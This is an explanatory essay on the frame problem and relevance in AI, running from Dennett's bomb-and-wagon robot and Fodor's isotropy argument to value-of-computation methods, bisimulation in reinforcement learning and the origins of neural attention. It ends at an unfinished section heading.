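In *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett tells a story about a robot called R1, which learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. R1 finds the room and the key. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 works out that pulling out the wagon will get the battery out, and it does so. R1's memory includes the fact that the bomb is on the wagon too, but R1 does not infer that the bomb will come out with the battery.

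R1 failed because of the ramification problem, like a robot that forgets the spoon in the cup. Its designers decide that the next model, R1D1, must also deduce the side effects of its plans. R1D1 comes up with the same plan, to pull out the wagon, and starts deducing. It proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the color of the walls. It has just begun to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels when the bomb explodes. R1D1 reasons correctly, but it could draw endless true conclusions, and the rules of logic don't rank the one about the bomb above the one about the walls.

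The designers therefore teach a third robot, R2D1, to label each implication as relevant or irrelevant and to ignore the irrelevant ones. R2D1 sits outside the room. When the designers yell at it to do something, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications and putting each one on a list of things to ignore, and the bomb goes off again.

R2D1 can't label an implication as relevant or irrelevant without deriving it first, so it does all of R1D1's work and the labeling as well. If a robot can derive a million implications and ten of them matter, even a perfect test of relevance has to run a million times. Marvin Minsky had made a similar point about logic, in a passage that Dennett quotes. Classical logic is monotonic, so adding axioms about relevance removes none of the unwanted theorems and adds more theorems stating that they are irrelevant. A non-monotonic logic can withdraw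 a conclusion, but drawing it first still takes time. Dennett concludes that a robot needs to work with a well-chosen part of its knowledge, and that it has to choose this part without going through everything it knows.

People seem to tell what is relevant without effort. Dennett gives the example of making himself a midnight snack of a turkey sandwich and a beer. He has to know that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle, that the turkey will come along when he carries the plate, and that he can't spread mayonnaise with the hand holding the jar. He doesn't think about any of this, but he would be surprised if the mayonnaise were as hard as concrete or if someone had glued the glass to the shelf. He could be surprised only if he had expected something else, so he was using what he knows about glasses and shelves without consciously reviewing it.

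Better knowledge of the world would not solve the problem. Dennett imagines an R1D1 that has the right probability for everything. It gives a probability of 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise, 0.999996 that there are no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon when the wagon moves. It still has to pick out the last of these as the relevant one. James Fetzer later argued that the frame problem is just a case of the problem of induction, which is how to justify conclusions about the future from past experience. Dennett's example is a good reason to doubt this, because his robot has no induction left to do and still faces the frame problem.

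The story shows that a robot can't determine what is relevant by deriving everything and filtering the results. A robot might still be able to fetch the relevant facts first, and Dennett doesn't claim that the story rules this out. He discusses one way to do this, storing stereotypes of familiar situations, such as Minsky's frames, that direct attention to what usually matters. These programs did well when events followed the stereotype, but when something odd happened, they carried on regardless, like insects, until a designer added a provision for that case.

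Dennett apologized to McCarthy and Hayes for taking over their term. McCarthy (1985), in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, proposed keeping "frame problem" for the narrow problem and finding another name for the wide one. He thought that non-monotonic reasoning had essentially solved the narrow problem, a year before Hanks and McDermott published their story about the gun. He also objected to Dennett's remark that a walking encyclopedia would walk over a cliff, for all its knowledge of cliffs. An encyclopedia wouldn't even walk, McCarthy replied, because it needs a mechanism that reasons from the facts to what it should do. But he admitted that no such program existed and that the difficulties of building one were poorly understood, which is close to what Dennett was saying. (McCarthy's strongest objection was to the mayonnaise, which he thought had no place in a turkey sandwich.)

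Hayes dismissed Fodor's version of the problem, saying that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas" (quoted in Gryz, 2013, *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*). His complaint that the philosophers had changed the subject is fair, but R2D1 would still have to work out what is relevant, whatever the problem is called.

### Two dots and a face

Relevance depends on context, so it is hard to give R2D1 rules about it in advance, such as "before moving a thing, check what is on it". Gryz points out that if the battery were on the floor, the robot could pick it up without worrying about a bomb on the wagon. If the next room were cold enough to freeze the bomb, pulling out the wagon would be safe, and the temperature, which no one had thought about, would matter. The relevant effect of taking a cup out of a cupboard also depends on what the robot is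 doing. If it is making tea, it can now fill the cup, whereas if it is cleaning the cupboard, the relevant effect is that it can now reach the shelf under the cup.

The rules therefore have to be different for different contexts, and the robot has to recognize which context it is in. Dreyfus, who had criticized AI since the 1960s, argued that this leads to a regress:

1. What is relevant depends on the context.
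2. A robot can recognize the context only from features of the situation.
3. Any situation has countless features, so the robot must already know which of them are relevant to recognizing the context.
4. By step 1, this depends on a wider context, which the robot has to recognize in the same way, and so on without end.

Gryz illustrates the regress with a drawing of a face. To see two dots as eyes, one must already have recognized the face, but the dots are part of what makes it look like a face.

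Researchers who wanted to write such rules could reply that the regress ends because a program needs only a limited number of contexts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics answered that AI had succeeded only in narrow areas such as chess, where the designer knows beforehand everything that could be relevant. That answer was stronger in 1992, when Dreyfus stated the regress, than it is now, because language models can discuss almost anything, although they don't use the kind of rules he was attacking.

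The last step is the weakest because it assumes that an agent has to work out every context from scratch. A robot sent to clean the cupboard has the context before it opens the door. An agent also doesn't have to recognize either the face or the eyes first. The dots and the oval around them each make a face slightly more likely, and a likely face makes it more likely that the dots are eyes. The two guesses can support each other until both are fairly certain.

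Dreyfus could accept all this, since he didn't think people face the regress. He drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty to argue that everyday activity depends on skills and on having a body, not on reasoning about facts. On this view, the frame problem is a pseudoproblem that comes from a mistaken picture of the mind. The regress is a good argument against a program that needs rules to choose its rules, but calling the frame problem a pseudoproblem goes too far. A skilled cook also responds to some features of a kitchen and not to others, and calling this a skill doesn't explain how the cook does it.

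### Botany and astronomy

Fodor came to the problem from psychology. *Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1983) argues that some parts of the mind are *modules*, specialized systems that use only a limited store of information. *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985) compares them to the blink reflex. If a friend jabs a finger toward your eye, you blink even if you are certain they would never hurt you, because the reflex has no access to what you believe about your friends. Perception has similar limits. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after you have measured them.

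Limits like these make a system fast, but they also make it ignore information it could use. In a commentary published with Fodor's précis, Gallistel and Cheng describe rats that seem to find their way back to hidden food using only the shape of their surroundings. The rats can see other distinctive features, but they don't use them to correct a mistake about where they are.

According to Fodor, any fact could turn out to be relevant to any belief. He called this property *isotropy*. A fact about photosynthesis in algae could matter to a theory about the stars, because "our botany constrains our astronomy", provided that someone can find the connection. Fodor also thought that how well the evidence supports a belief depends on all of one's beliefs together. For example, two theories may make the same predictions, but one may still be better because it makes science as a whole simpler.

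His argument about the frame problem then goes roughly as follows:

1. Revising beliefs is isotropic, so anything an agent knows could bear on what it should believe next.
2. A computer can revise its beliefs in a reasonable time only if there is a boundary around the information it consults.
3. Nobody can draw this boundary in advance without leaving out things that may turn out to be relevant.
4. So nobody knows how a computer could revise its beliefs both sensibly and in time, although people do it every day.

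Fodor called the problem of when to stop thinking "Hamlet's problem". A robot that stops too soon ends up like R1, and one that doesn't stop ends up like R1D1. Fodor concluded that cognitive science had made almost no progress in explaining thinking, and that modules might be the only parts of the mind we can seriously hope to understand.

The premise about isotropy relies on comparing everyday thinking to science. The philosopher Clark Glymour, in another commentary on Fodor's précis, objected that even scientists don't work like this. Astrophysicists never seriously cite facts about plants. Scientists learn to keep their subjects apart and check them against each other at a few points to make sure they agree. For example, a new particle theory has to agree with quantum theory, but if quantum theory already agrees with chemistry and biology, nobody has to compare the new theory with those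 as well.

Fodor accepted that nobody goes through all their beliefs one by one. He thought the beliefs must somehow have an influence "without each standing up and being counted", and admitted he didn't know how. But he thought Glymour's checks only moved the problem, since someone has to decide which connections between theories are worth checking.

Glymour's description fits most of what scientists do, but not some of their greatest discoveries. Dietrich and Fields (1995), in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*, point out that the structure of the solar system turned out to be relevant to the structure of the atom. When biologists rediscovered Mendel's work on heredity in the early 20th century, they thought it was an alternative to Darwin's theory and only later saw that it supports Darwin. So Fodor is right that relevant facts can come from anywhere.

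Still, it took many scientists many years to make these connections, while a person deciding whether to pull a wagon has a few seconds. Philosophers disagree about how much scientific and everyday thinking have in common. *Fodor on global cognition and scientific inference* defends the comparison against criticism from Tim Fuller and Richard Samuels, but concludes that everyday thinking isn't like science in quite the way Fodor claimed.

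### Bananas and mandolins

Search engines cast doubt on the premise that a computer must limit what information it can consult. If you search for "banana" and "mandolin", the engine finds every page that contains both words, out of several billion, in a fraction of a second. No page is excluded in advance, but the engine doesn't have to read them all because it has already built an index that lists the pages for each word. A robot with a similar index of its own memory could retrieve anything it knows without examining all of its memory.

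According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the difficulty lies in knowing what to look for, not in finding it. A user tells a search engine to look for bananas and mandolins, whereas a robot would have to work out for itself that they were relevant to what it was doing.

This answer is right, but a smaller problem than Fodor's remains. A program can often take the words to look up from its plan. R1 is about to move the wagon, so it could look up "wagon" and find that the bomb is on it. It is harder to know what to look up when the relevant fact has no obvious connection to the plan, like the temperature that would freeze the bomb. So a program doesn't need a limit on what it is able to consult, but it still needs a good way to choose what to look up.

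### What to cook for Granny

Drew McDermott called AI "innocent of the frame problem" in the title of his 1987 reply to the philosophers. He pointed out that people also miss the consequences of their actions, even when they have all the information they need, as beginners at chess do. Meanwhile, AI programs got by with the sleeping dog strategy. Dennett agrees that people are far from perfect. For example, they plan how to get a piano upstairs, then run into an obstacle they could easily have foreseen. He suspects that people stay out of trouble partly by checking how things are going as they act.

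Fodor rightly answered that human error doesn't show where to draw the boundary between relevant and irrelevant facts. If making mistakes were all that mattered, a robot that ignored facts at random would count as humanlike. But once he admits that people miss relevant facts, his own argument needs a closer look.

Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, ask us to imagine inviting Granny to dinner. You decide to cook osso bucco, an Italian veal dish, because she likes Italian food, raves about a restaurant that specializes in osso bucco, and has complained that you always give her kedgeree. You don't remember that she once told you good veal had become impossible to find. This was relevant and in your memory, but your choice was still reasonable. If being rational meant using all the relevant evidence, nobody would be rational, and there would be no human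 ability here for a computer to match.

Fodor's 1987 paper is inconsistent about how much of the relevant evidence a rational thinker must use. He calls modules irrational because they use "less than all the evidence that is relevant and available", but he also describes rational thinking as using "a nonarbitrary sample" of that evidence. If he means all of it, Dietrich and Fields have a good argument that nothing could meet the requirement. We often learn only afterwards what was relevant, so a thinker that wanted to be sure of missing nothing would have to check every fact in the universe. No physical system, including the brain, could do this. If he means only a sample, their argument doesn't apply, but there is also no proof that a computer can't meet the requirement.

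The weakest step in Fodor's argument is the one from "anything could be relevant" to "everything relevant has to be considered". Without that step, it doesn't matter if the boundary on what an agent considers leaves out something relevant, because people's boundaries do too. The agent still has to choose a boundary that is good enough most of the time, and how to do that is the question Fodor put to McDermott.

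Dietrich and Fields propose that the mind should look at the obviously relevant beliefs, but should also compare a new idea almost at random with beliefs that are slightly similar to it. They call this strategy "promiscuous" and leave many of its details unspecified. In *On Fodor's Problem*, Carruthers sketches a mind made of modules, in which sentences of ordinary language combine the modules' results. In *So How Does the Mind Work?*, Pinker objects that Fodor attacks the idea that the mind is built like a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that works step by step, while the mind could be a different kind of computer.

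### Fodor's refrigerator

Fodor also objected to the law of inertia, which is usually justified on the grounds that most facts stay the same when an event occurs. Some events are exceptions, such as a bomb that changes almost everything in a room, but Fodor's main doubt was about what "most facts" means. He defined a *fridgeon* as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is on. Every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon when he switches the refrigerator on and stops being one when he switches it off. If these count as changes, flipping the switch changes an astronomical number of facts.

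This isn't a problem for logic, which can deal with fridgeons in one line:

```
fridgeon(x, s) ≡ particle(x) ∧ on(fridge, s)
```

A program with this definition can apply the law of inertia to the refrigerator alone, and work out whether something is a fridgeon only when asked. But logic also allows us to treat "fridgeon" as the basic term and say that the refrigerator is on if some particle is a fridgeon. The program would then have to update a separate fact about every particle whenever someone used the switch. Logic provides no basis for choosing between these descriptions.

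The philosopher Nelson Goodman found a similar problem with induction in 1954. A thing is *grue* if it is green before some future time t or blue from then on. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green", but if all emeralds are grue, they will be blue after t. The law of inertia has the same problem. If we assume an emerald stays green, we expect it to be green after t, but if we assume it stays grue, we expect it to be blue. The law gives sensible answers only if we apply it to the right predicates.

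Fodor thought finding a general principle for choosing the right predicates would be an enormous task. It would require a vocabulary in which the shortest description of the world was always the best theory of it, and he wrote that by the time we had one, "most of science will be finished".

Gryz replies that we don't need strange predicates to make this point. The location of an elementary particle is an ordinary property, and it changes far more often than Fodor switches his refrigerator on or off. We ignore it because it makes no difference to anything we do. In his view, choosing the right predicates may just be a matter of choosing the relevant ones, so fridgeons don't add a problem beyond relevance.

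Fodor's argument is weakest where he concludes that a robot is in trouble because we have no general principle for excluding concepts like fridgeon. We have no agreed principle that rules out grue either, yet people still correctly predict that emeralds will be green next year. A designer can give a robot predicates for color and position, and the law of inertia will work well with them, as it did in the programs that used it. The argument matters more for a robot that has to form its own concepts. Sperber and Wilson suggest how such a robot might avoid fridgeons: it should prefer concepts that support further inferences. If you learn that a particle is a fridgeon, nothing else follows. If you learn that some food is refrigerated, you can infer that it will keep longer and taste different, and draw more conclusions from those. Because astrology also supports many inferences, they add that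 the concepts should belong to theories that are roughly true.

### When to stop thinking

Sperber and Wilson answer Hamlet's problem with their *relevance theory*, which treats thinking as a trade-off between the *effect* of information and the *effort* of processing it. The effect is how much the information lets you add to or revise your beliefs. Information is more relevant if it has more effect for the same effort, or the same effect for less effort.

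They give the example of a lottery with prizes of $10, $500 and $1,000. You have a ticket, and you might hear one of three things:

- You have won $500.
- You have won $10, $500 or $1,000.
- Exactly one of these two statements is true: that you failed to win $500, and that 49 isn't the square root of 2207.

"You have won $500" is more relevant than the list of three prizes, because you learn everything you would from the list and also which prize you won. The sentence about the square root gives you the same information as "You have won $500": the statement about 49 is true, so the other one must be false, and you have won. But the square root sentence is less relevant because it takes more work to understand.

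A mind can't compare every possible piece of information in this way, since the comparison would take more effort than it was worth. Sperber and Wilson suggest that it starts with whatever takes the least effort, by noticing what stands out and interpreting it using what comes to mind first. This can work because evolution and learning have made people notice what is likely to matter. They notice sudden noises more than constant ones, and moving things more than still ones. If you see a snake, what you know about snakes comes to mind, and unrelated knowledge doesn't. This also stops Dreyfus's regress, because a loud bang can get your attention without your having to work out the context first.

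Hamlet has trouble knowing when to stop thinking because he has only one thing on his mind. Most people have several lines of thought competing for their attention. The mind can put more effort into a line of thought while it is producing results, and less when it stops producing them. It doesn't have to calculate how relevant anything is, as long as it responds to whether its results are getting better or worse. Sperber and Wilson compare this to climbing a hill blind by feeling which way the ground slopes. They accept that such a mind will waste time on some useless ideas and give up too soon on some brilliant ones. This makes any one person very unlikely to make a great scientific discovery, which they think is true of real people.

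This answers the question of when to stop well, and others have worked out similar trade-offs mathematically, but it answers the question of where to look less completely. Dan Chiappe and André Kukla, to whom Sperber and Wilson were replying, had objected that the theory depends on memory storing related facts together but doesn't say which facts are related. Sperber and Wilson agreed that they had no theory of memory. If R1 followed the path of least effort, it would consider the bomb only if thinking about the wagon brought the bomb to mind, and someone would still have to build a memory that works like that.

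## How can an agent with limited time decide what to consider?

Twenty yes-or-no facts, such as whether the door is locked and whether the bomb is on the wagon, can combine in 1,048,576 ways, and each further fact doubles the number. An agent that keeps only five of them has 32 combinations, which it could go through one by one. But it also has to choose which facts to keep. There are 15,504 ways to pick five facts out of 20. If the agent may keep any number of them, there are 1,048,576 possible selections, so comparing them all takes as many steps as going through every combination of the 20 facts.

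The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s for judging a decision by how well the agent used the time, memory and computing power it had, an idea known as *bounded rationality*. Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking then becomes the question of whether another minute of thought would help the agent more than using that minute for something else.

### What a thought is worth

In 1991, the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out how to apply decision theory to thinking. They treated a computation as one more action, which takes time and may bring a benefit. In *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of their chapter, Liu (1999) lists two cases in which computing is pointless: the time spent outweighs the benefit, or the result can't make any difference. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* calls the quantity to be estimated the "expected value of computation"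 and describes its use in medical decisions.

For a single check, it comes to this:

```
value = (chance that the check changes the choice)
        × (gain if it does)
        − (cost of the check)
```

Suppose a robot is about to pull a wagon out of a room and could first look at what is on it. Looking lowers its score by 1 point and has a 1 in 100 chance of leading it to a plan worth 50 points more. The expected gain is 0.5 points, less than the 1 point lost, so the robot should pull without looking. If the wagon might hold a bomb and a better plan would save 5,000 points, with the same 1 in 100 chance, the expected gain is 50 points and the robot should look.

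On this measure, a fact matters only if it could change what the agent does. R1D1's proof that pulling out the wagon won't change the color of the walls cannot change its plan, so the proof is a waste however little time it takes. Sperber and Wilson's measure is broader, because they count any worthwhile change in belief as an effect. If R1D1 learned that the wheels squeak, its beliefs would change, but it would still pull out the wagon.

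A robot that values checks one at a time can skip checks that are worthwhile only together. Suppose a safe holds 50 points, and half of its combination is in each of two drawers. Opening a drawer takes 1 point off the robot's score. Half a combination is useless, so opening either drawer alone has a value of −1, and the robot opens neither, although opening both would earn it 48 points. It could avoid this mistake by evaluating whole sequences of checks, but the number of sequences grows even faster than the number of facts.

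*Learning to Select Computations* (2018) describes choosing computations optimally as itself intractable, and proposes a program that learns to approximate the optimal choice. The program relies on two quantities that are easier to estimate than a computation's true value, which lies between them. One is what the agent would gain by doing one more computation and then acting, and the other is what it would gain from perfect information. For the first drawer, before the deduction for examining it, the two quantities are 0 and 50. The true value is 49, because 1 must still be deducted for examining the other drawer.

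None of this explains where the 1 in 100 estimate came from. If the robot needs such an estimate for every fact it knows, it has the same problem as R2D1. It also can't judge whether a check is worth making if it hasn't thought of that check. Fodor's demand for a principled boundary has therefore not been met.

An agent can estimate from experience how often some checks will change its plan. If a robot has moved 1,000 wagons and had to change its plan ten times because of something on them, it can estimate a 1 in 100 chance that looking at what is on the next wagon will change its plan. This one estimate covers anything that could be on a wagon, so the robot doesn't have to consider bombs or any other particular object. But the robot could collect this statistic only because someone, or some earlier learning, had already picked out "what is on the thing I'm about to move" as something to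 track. The value of computation gives a good rule for when to stop checking, provided that the agent already has a short list of checks and a rough idea of how often each one changes the plan.

### Mary's cycling gloves

A different approach is to choose a small model of the world and reason inside it. Icard and Goodman (2015) apply this to knowledge about causes in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*. They assume that everything an agent knows about causes forms one huge network. Each variable is a point, arrows run from causes to effects, and each variable's probability depends on its direct causes. Calculating with the whole network would take far too long, so the agent uses a *submodel*, which leaves out some of the variables.

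The best submodel is the one with the lowest total of two penalties:

```
(distance between its answer and the full network's answer)
    + (cost of using it)
```

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure, in bits, of the information lost by using one set of probabilities in place of another. The penalty for effort can be a fixed amount per variable. If the evidence the agent already has makes a variable uninformative about the question, the agent should therefore drop it, since this saves effort and loses no accuracy.

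A weather-prediction example shows how small the best submodel can be. Suppose air pressure is high or low each day and stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9, while the sky (sunny or cloudy) matches the pressure with probability 0.8. The sky on every past day, however long ago, is then evidence about today's pressure. Icard and Goodman penalized models 0.02 bits for each day included, and varied how strongly each day's pressure depends on the previous day's. At every strength they tried, the best model went back at most three days. With any penalty above zero, the best number of days is finite.

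A smaller model takes less computation, and Icard and Goodman found cases where it also leads to better decisions. In one example, Mary is wearing cycling gloves. This suggests that she is going cycling and so has her bicycle with her, but she might be wearing them because she has lost her usual gloves. The smaller model leaves out the lost gloves. In one version, Mary goes cycling half the time and has lost her usual gloves half the time, each cause always produces its effects, and each effect has a 5% chance of happening anyway. The full model then gives a probability of 0.673 that she has her bicycle, and the smaller model gives 0.955, which is far too high.

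The agent now has to guess whether she has the bicycle. Calculating the exact probability in a large network takes a lot of computation, so Icard and Goodman consider an agent that *samples*. It imagines a single case, drawn at random according to the model's probabilities, and acts as if that case were true.

| | Full network | Submodel |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that Mary has her bicycle | 0.673 | 0.955 |
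| Correct guesses from one imagined case | 56% | 66% |
| Correct guesses if the agent always picks the likelier answer | 67% | 67% |

With the full network, the agent imagines Mary without her bicycle about a third of the time and guesses wrong in most of those cases. The submodel happens to be overconfident in the more likely answer, which cancels some of the sampling noise but doesn't help an agent that calculates exactly.

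The submodel loses its advantage when its overconfidence favors the wrong answer. If Mary goes cycling only 30% of the time and has lost her usual gloves 90% of the time, the same calculation gives 54% correct guesses with the full network and 38% with the submodel. Averaged over all the settings that Icard and Goodman tried, the full network scored 0.024 higher, where a correct guess is worth 1. An agent therefore does better on average to ignore the lost gloves, unless the effort of considering them is worth less than 0.024 on the same scale.

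They also compared the theory with what people do. Psychologists have found that people often ignore alternative causes when they predict an effect from a cause, but consider them when they diagnose a cause from its effect. Ignoring the alternative loses much less information in prediction (0.357 bits on average) than in diagnosis (0.916 bits, if the effect has a 5% chance of happening by itself), so people seem to neglect alternatives where it does less harm. However, this explanation works only for an agent that calculates almost exactly. For an agent that samples a single case, neglect does more harm in prediction than in diagnosis (0.198 against 0.044). The result about Mary's gloves thus holds only for an agent that samples once, and the result about human neglect only for one that samples many times. Both could be true of people on different occasions, but together they are weaker evidence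 than they seem. People also ignore alternatives in some cases where this leads to badly wrong predictions.

Icard and Goodman acknowledge that their analysis takes a "god's eye" point of view. They measure a submodel's error by comparing its answer with the full network's, but an agent that had the full network's answer wouldn't need a submodel. Their results support Sperber and Wilson's point that a rational agent can leave out relevant facts, but they leave open how the agent finds the right submodel in time.

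### Building a model for one tournament

Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, propose a way to decide what to consider. In their system, a language model writes a small model from scratch for each new situation, rather than cutting one out of a bigger model. An ordinary algorithm then reasons inside the small model.

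They tested the system on short stories about sports. In one of them, four people play tug-of-war in changing pairs:

- Peyton and Avery lose to Blake and Casey.
- Peyton and Blake lose to Avery and Casey.
- Peyton and Casey lose to Avery and Blake.

Peyton loses every match, each time with a different partner, so Peyton is probably weak, or perhaps strong but not trying. The questions are about how strong the players are, how much effort they put into a particular match, and who would win a new one.

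The system works in stages:

1. The language model, Llama-3.1-70B, translates each sentence and question into a line of code. The code may mention quantities that nothing has defined yet, such as an athlete's strength.
2. It writes eight descriptions of the background knowledge that might matter, for example that stronger athletes tend to row faster, each with a list of which variables depend on which. It then scores the eight and keeps the best.
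3. It turns that description into a *probabilistic program*, a program that makes random choices according to stated probabilities. Each run produces one imaginary tournament.
4. A standard algorithm runs the program many times, throws away every tournament that contradicts the reported results, and reads the answers off those that remain.

The relevance problem arises in the second stage. In one story, a spectator mentions that Kay pulled a shoulder muscle in the first match. No programmer had prepared a tug-of-war model that included shoulder injuries. The language model added a variable for the injury, gave it a 5% chance of happening in any match, and reduced an injured athlete's pulling strength by 30%.

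Wong and colleagues ran three experiments with human participants, who gave five answers to each question so that they could express uncertainty. In the first, 78 people read stories that explained how strength and effort combine. In the second, 80 people read the same stories with most of the explanation removed. In the third, 20 people judged nine stories, each with a new detail that someone else had made up, such as an injury or an energy drink. The system's answers matched people's about as closely as the answers of one half of the participants matched those of the other half. They were generally closer to people's answers than those of Llama-3.1-70B alone, with or without written reasoning, and the gap was largest in the third experiment. In biathlon, the least familiar of the three sports, the system and Llama alone did about equally well. Llama's answers tended to change too much after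 a surprising result. When a fast racer lost once to a slow one, the model often switched to rating the slow one as faster.

The third experiment is the closest to Fodor's worry, since nobody can list in advance everything a spectator might bring up. But it tests only part of the relevance problem. Wong and colleagues asked writers for details that would change the writers' own predictions, and excluded writers whose predictions didn't change as instructed, so every added detail was relevant and already in the story. The system had to work out how a pulled muscle matters, which is hard, but it never had to ignore an irrelevant detail, such as the color of Kay's shoes, or remember an injury that the story left out.

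The system also had trouble with the old problem of tracking what stays true over time. A pulled muscle, for example, is a fluent that stays true in later matches, but the programs often failed to carry it forward until Wong and colleagues supplied ready-made functions for "in any previous match". The programs generally stuck closely to the examples in the instructions.

Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024, and much stronger models now exist. Wong and colleagues expected such models to do better on the stories by themselves and also to write better programs, so it is unclear how much the separate program would still add. In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), Tenenbaum, who worked on the system, argues on principle that language models should handle language and probabilistic programs should handle reasoning. But in this system, the language model also selects what is relevant, having learned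 from a huge amount of text what people mention in connection with tug-of-war. Icard and Goodman left this step open, and no one has explained how the model does it.

### When two states count as one

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards, has an exact definition of what an agent can ignore. Two states are *bisimilar* if every action brings the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. In symbols, a way of grouping states is a *bisimulation* if any two states s and t in the same group satisfy

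```
R(s, a) = R(t, a)            for every action a
P(G | s, a) = P(G | t, a)    for every action a and every group G
```

where R is the reward and P(G | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s into group G. A difference between states is irrelevant if states that differ only in that way can share a group.

One can compute the groups by starting with too few and splitting them, even though the definition seems circular. A simplified R1 example has three yes-or-no facts: whether R1 has pulled the wagon out yet, whether the bomb is on the wagon, and whether the walls are red. That makes eight states. Before pulling, R1 can pull or wait, and neither brings any reward. After pulling, any next action brings a reward of −100 if the bomb is on the wagon and 10 if it isn't.

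- Grouping by immediate reward gives three groups: the four states before pulling, the two after pulling with the bomb, and the two after pulling without it.
- The four states before pulling don't all lead to the same place. With the bomb on the wagon, pulling leads to the group worth −100, and otherwise to the group worth 10. So this group splits in two.
- No group needs splitting again. There are four groups, and in each of them the walls can be red or not.

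The bomb is relevant even before it affects the reward, because pulling the wagon leads to a state where it does. R1 missed this. The color of the walls is left out without anyone having to label it irrelevant. If only five of 20 yes-or-no facts affect the rewards, directly or through each other, the 1,048,576 possible states can be reduced to at most 32 groups.

This procedure goes through every state, so an agent that sees the world through a camera can't use it and has to learn an approximation. Many methods learn a distance between states, which adds the difference in reward to the difference in what comes next. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found two faults in the usual distance in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. It defines the difference in reward too imprecisely to tell some situations apart, and it fixes the weights of the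 two parts in advance, although their importance varies with the task and the stage of training.

An exact bisimulation distance would filter out all the noise, but learned approximations lose that guarantee. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, tested five of them on 370 combinations of task and noise, with disappointing results. Networks trained on the distance alone filtered out some noise, but less than networks trained simply to predict their own next internal state. Earlier studies had mostly used gray videos as distracting backgrounds, which Luo and colleagues found made the tasks hardly any harder than a plain background did.

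*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method, VIBES, that does better. The paper starts from the example of a self-driving car, which has to keep track of traffic lights but not of the leaves on the trees. Dreamer, a well-known family of learning systems, compresses each camera image into a short internal state and learns by reconstructing the image from it, so reproducing the leaves counts as much as reproducing the lights. Instead of reconstructing images, VIBES requires its internal state to predict the reward, and to predict the next internal state as accurately as a second network that is given the agent's whole history. If the second network predicts better, the internal state has lost relevant information. An internal state that kept every leaf would also meet both requirements, so VIBES limits how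 much the state can hold.

The tests of VIBES used six simulated control tasks with changing colors, a moving camera and videos playing in the background. The test videos were new to the system. Out of a possible 1,000 points, VIBES averaged 701, compared with 599 for the best earlier method and 277 for DreamerV3. DBC, an early method that learns a bisimulation distance, scored 68. It had also come last in Luo and colleagues' study.

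In one task, which is to move an arm to a target, VIBES scored 930, and no earlier method scored above 600. Freed and colleagues suspect that many methods focus on what the agent's actions can change. The arm can't move the target, so these methods tend to neglect it, although the reward depends on it.

In two further tasks, a robot arm had to lift a cube or turn a faucet in front of pictures of real rooms. For each moment, Freed and colleagues looked up the five most similar internal states from other attempts. In DreamerV3, about 41% of these came from attempts with the same room, compared with 8% and 6% in VIBES. For a system that ignored the room, the figure would be about 1%. Yet DreamerV3, which used about three times as many learned parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), did at least as well on both tasks, so keeping irrelevant details does little harm to a system with spare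 capacity.

All of this depends on the reward. Suppose someone asks the simplified R1 to repaint the room if the walls are red. States with red walls and states with other walls now call for different actions, but R1 has been treating them as the same, so it can't tell from its internal state which kind of room it is in. Freed and colleagues list as a limitation of VIBES that it has to relearn its internal states whenever the reward changes. Bisimulation determines exactly what is relevant, but only after someone has specified the task and the agent has learned, or been told, what its actions lead to.

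An agent could try to avoid the relearning by making the current task part of the state, but it would then have to keep every fact that could matter to any task it might get. If a household robot might have to answer a question about any of the 20 facts, no two of the 1,048,576 states are equivalent, so the robot can't ignore any fact in advance. This is close to what Fodor meant by isotropy. Large systems such as DreamerV4 learn from video without filtering for a particular task, which takes far more data and much bigger networks.

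## How does attention in a neural network select information?

An agent that can't tell in advance which facts it will need can keep them all and choose among them again at every step. Language models do this with the text in their context window. They use an *attention mechanism*, a simple arithmetic operation that gives each item of input a weight and combines the items in proportion to those weights. The name comes from psychology.

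### A whole sentence in one vector

In 2014, a typical translation network had an encoder, which read the source sentence word by word and compressed it into one *vector* (a list of numbers), and a decoder, which wrote the translation from that vector. The vector had the same length however long the sentence was, so long sentences were translated badly. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, give the example of a long sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients, based on his status as a health care worker. The French translation starts well but ends by basing the right on the state of his health instead.

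"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" describes a network that keeps a separate vector for each source word. Before the decoder produces a French word, it scores all the source vectors, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average. This helps even with "the", which can be *le*, *la*, *les* or *l'* in French, depending on the noun. For "the man", the network put weight on both English words and correctly produced *l'homme*.

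Bahdanau and colleagues trained translation networks with and without attention on sentences of up to 50 words. Attention raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a 100-point scale, from 17.8 to 26.8. Translation quality fell sharply on longer sentences without attention but stayed steady with it, even beyond 50 words.

These networks still read one word at a time, because each step needed the previous step's result. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) replaced this sequential reading with more attention. In their network, the *transformer*, every token can draw directly on every other, and a computer can process all the tokens of a training text at once. After three and a half days of training on eight processors, the transformer beat the best earlier systems at translating English into German by more than 2 BLEU points.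 Most language models are now transformers.

### Queries, keys and values

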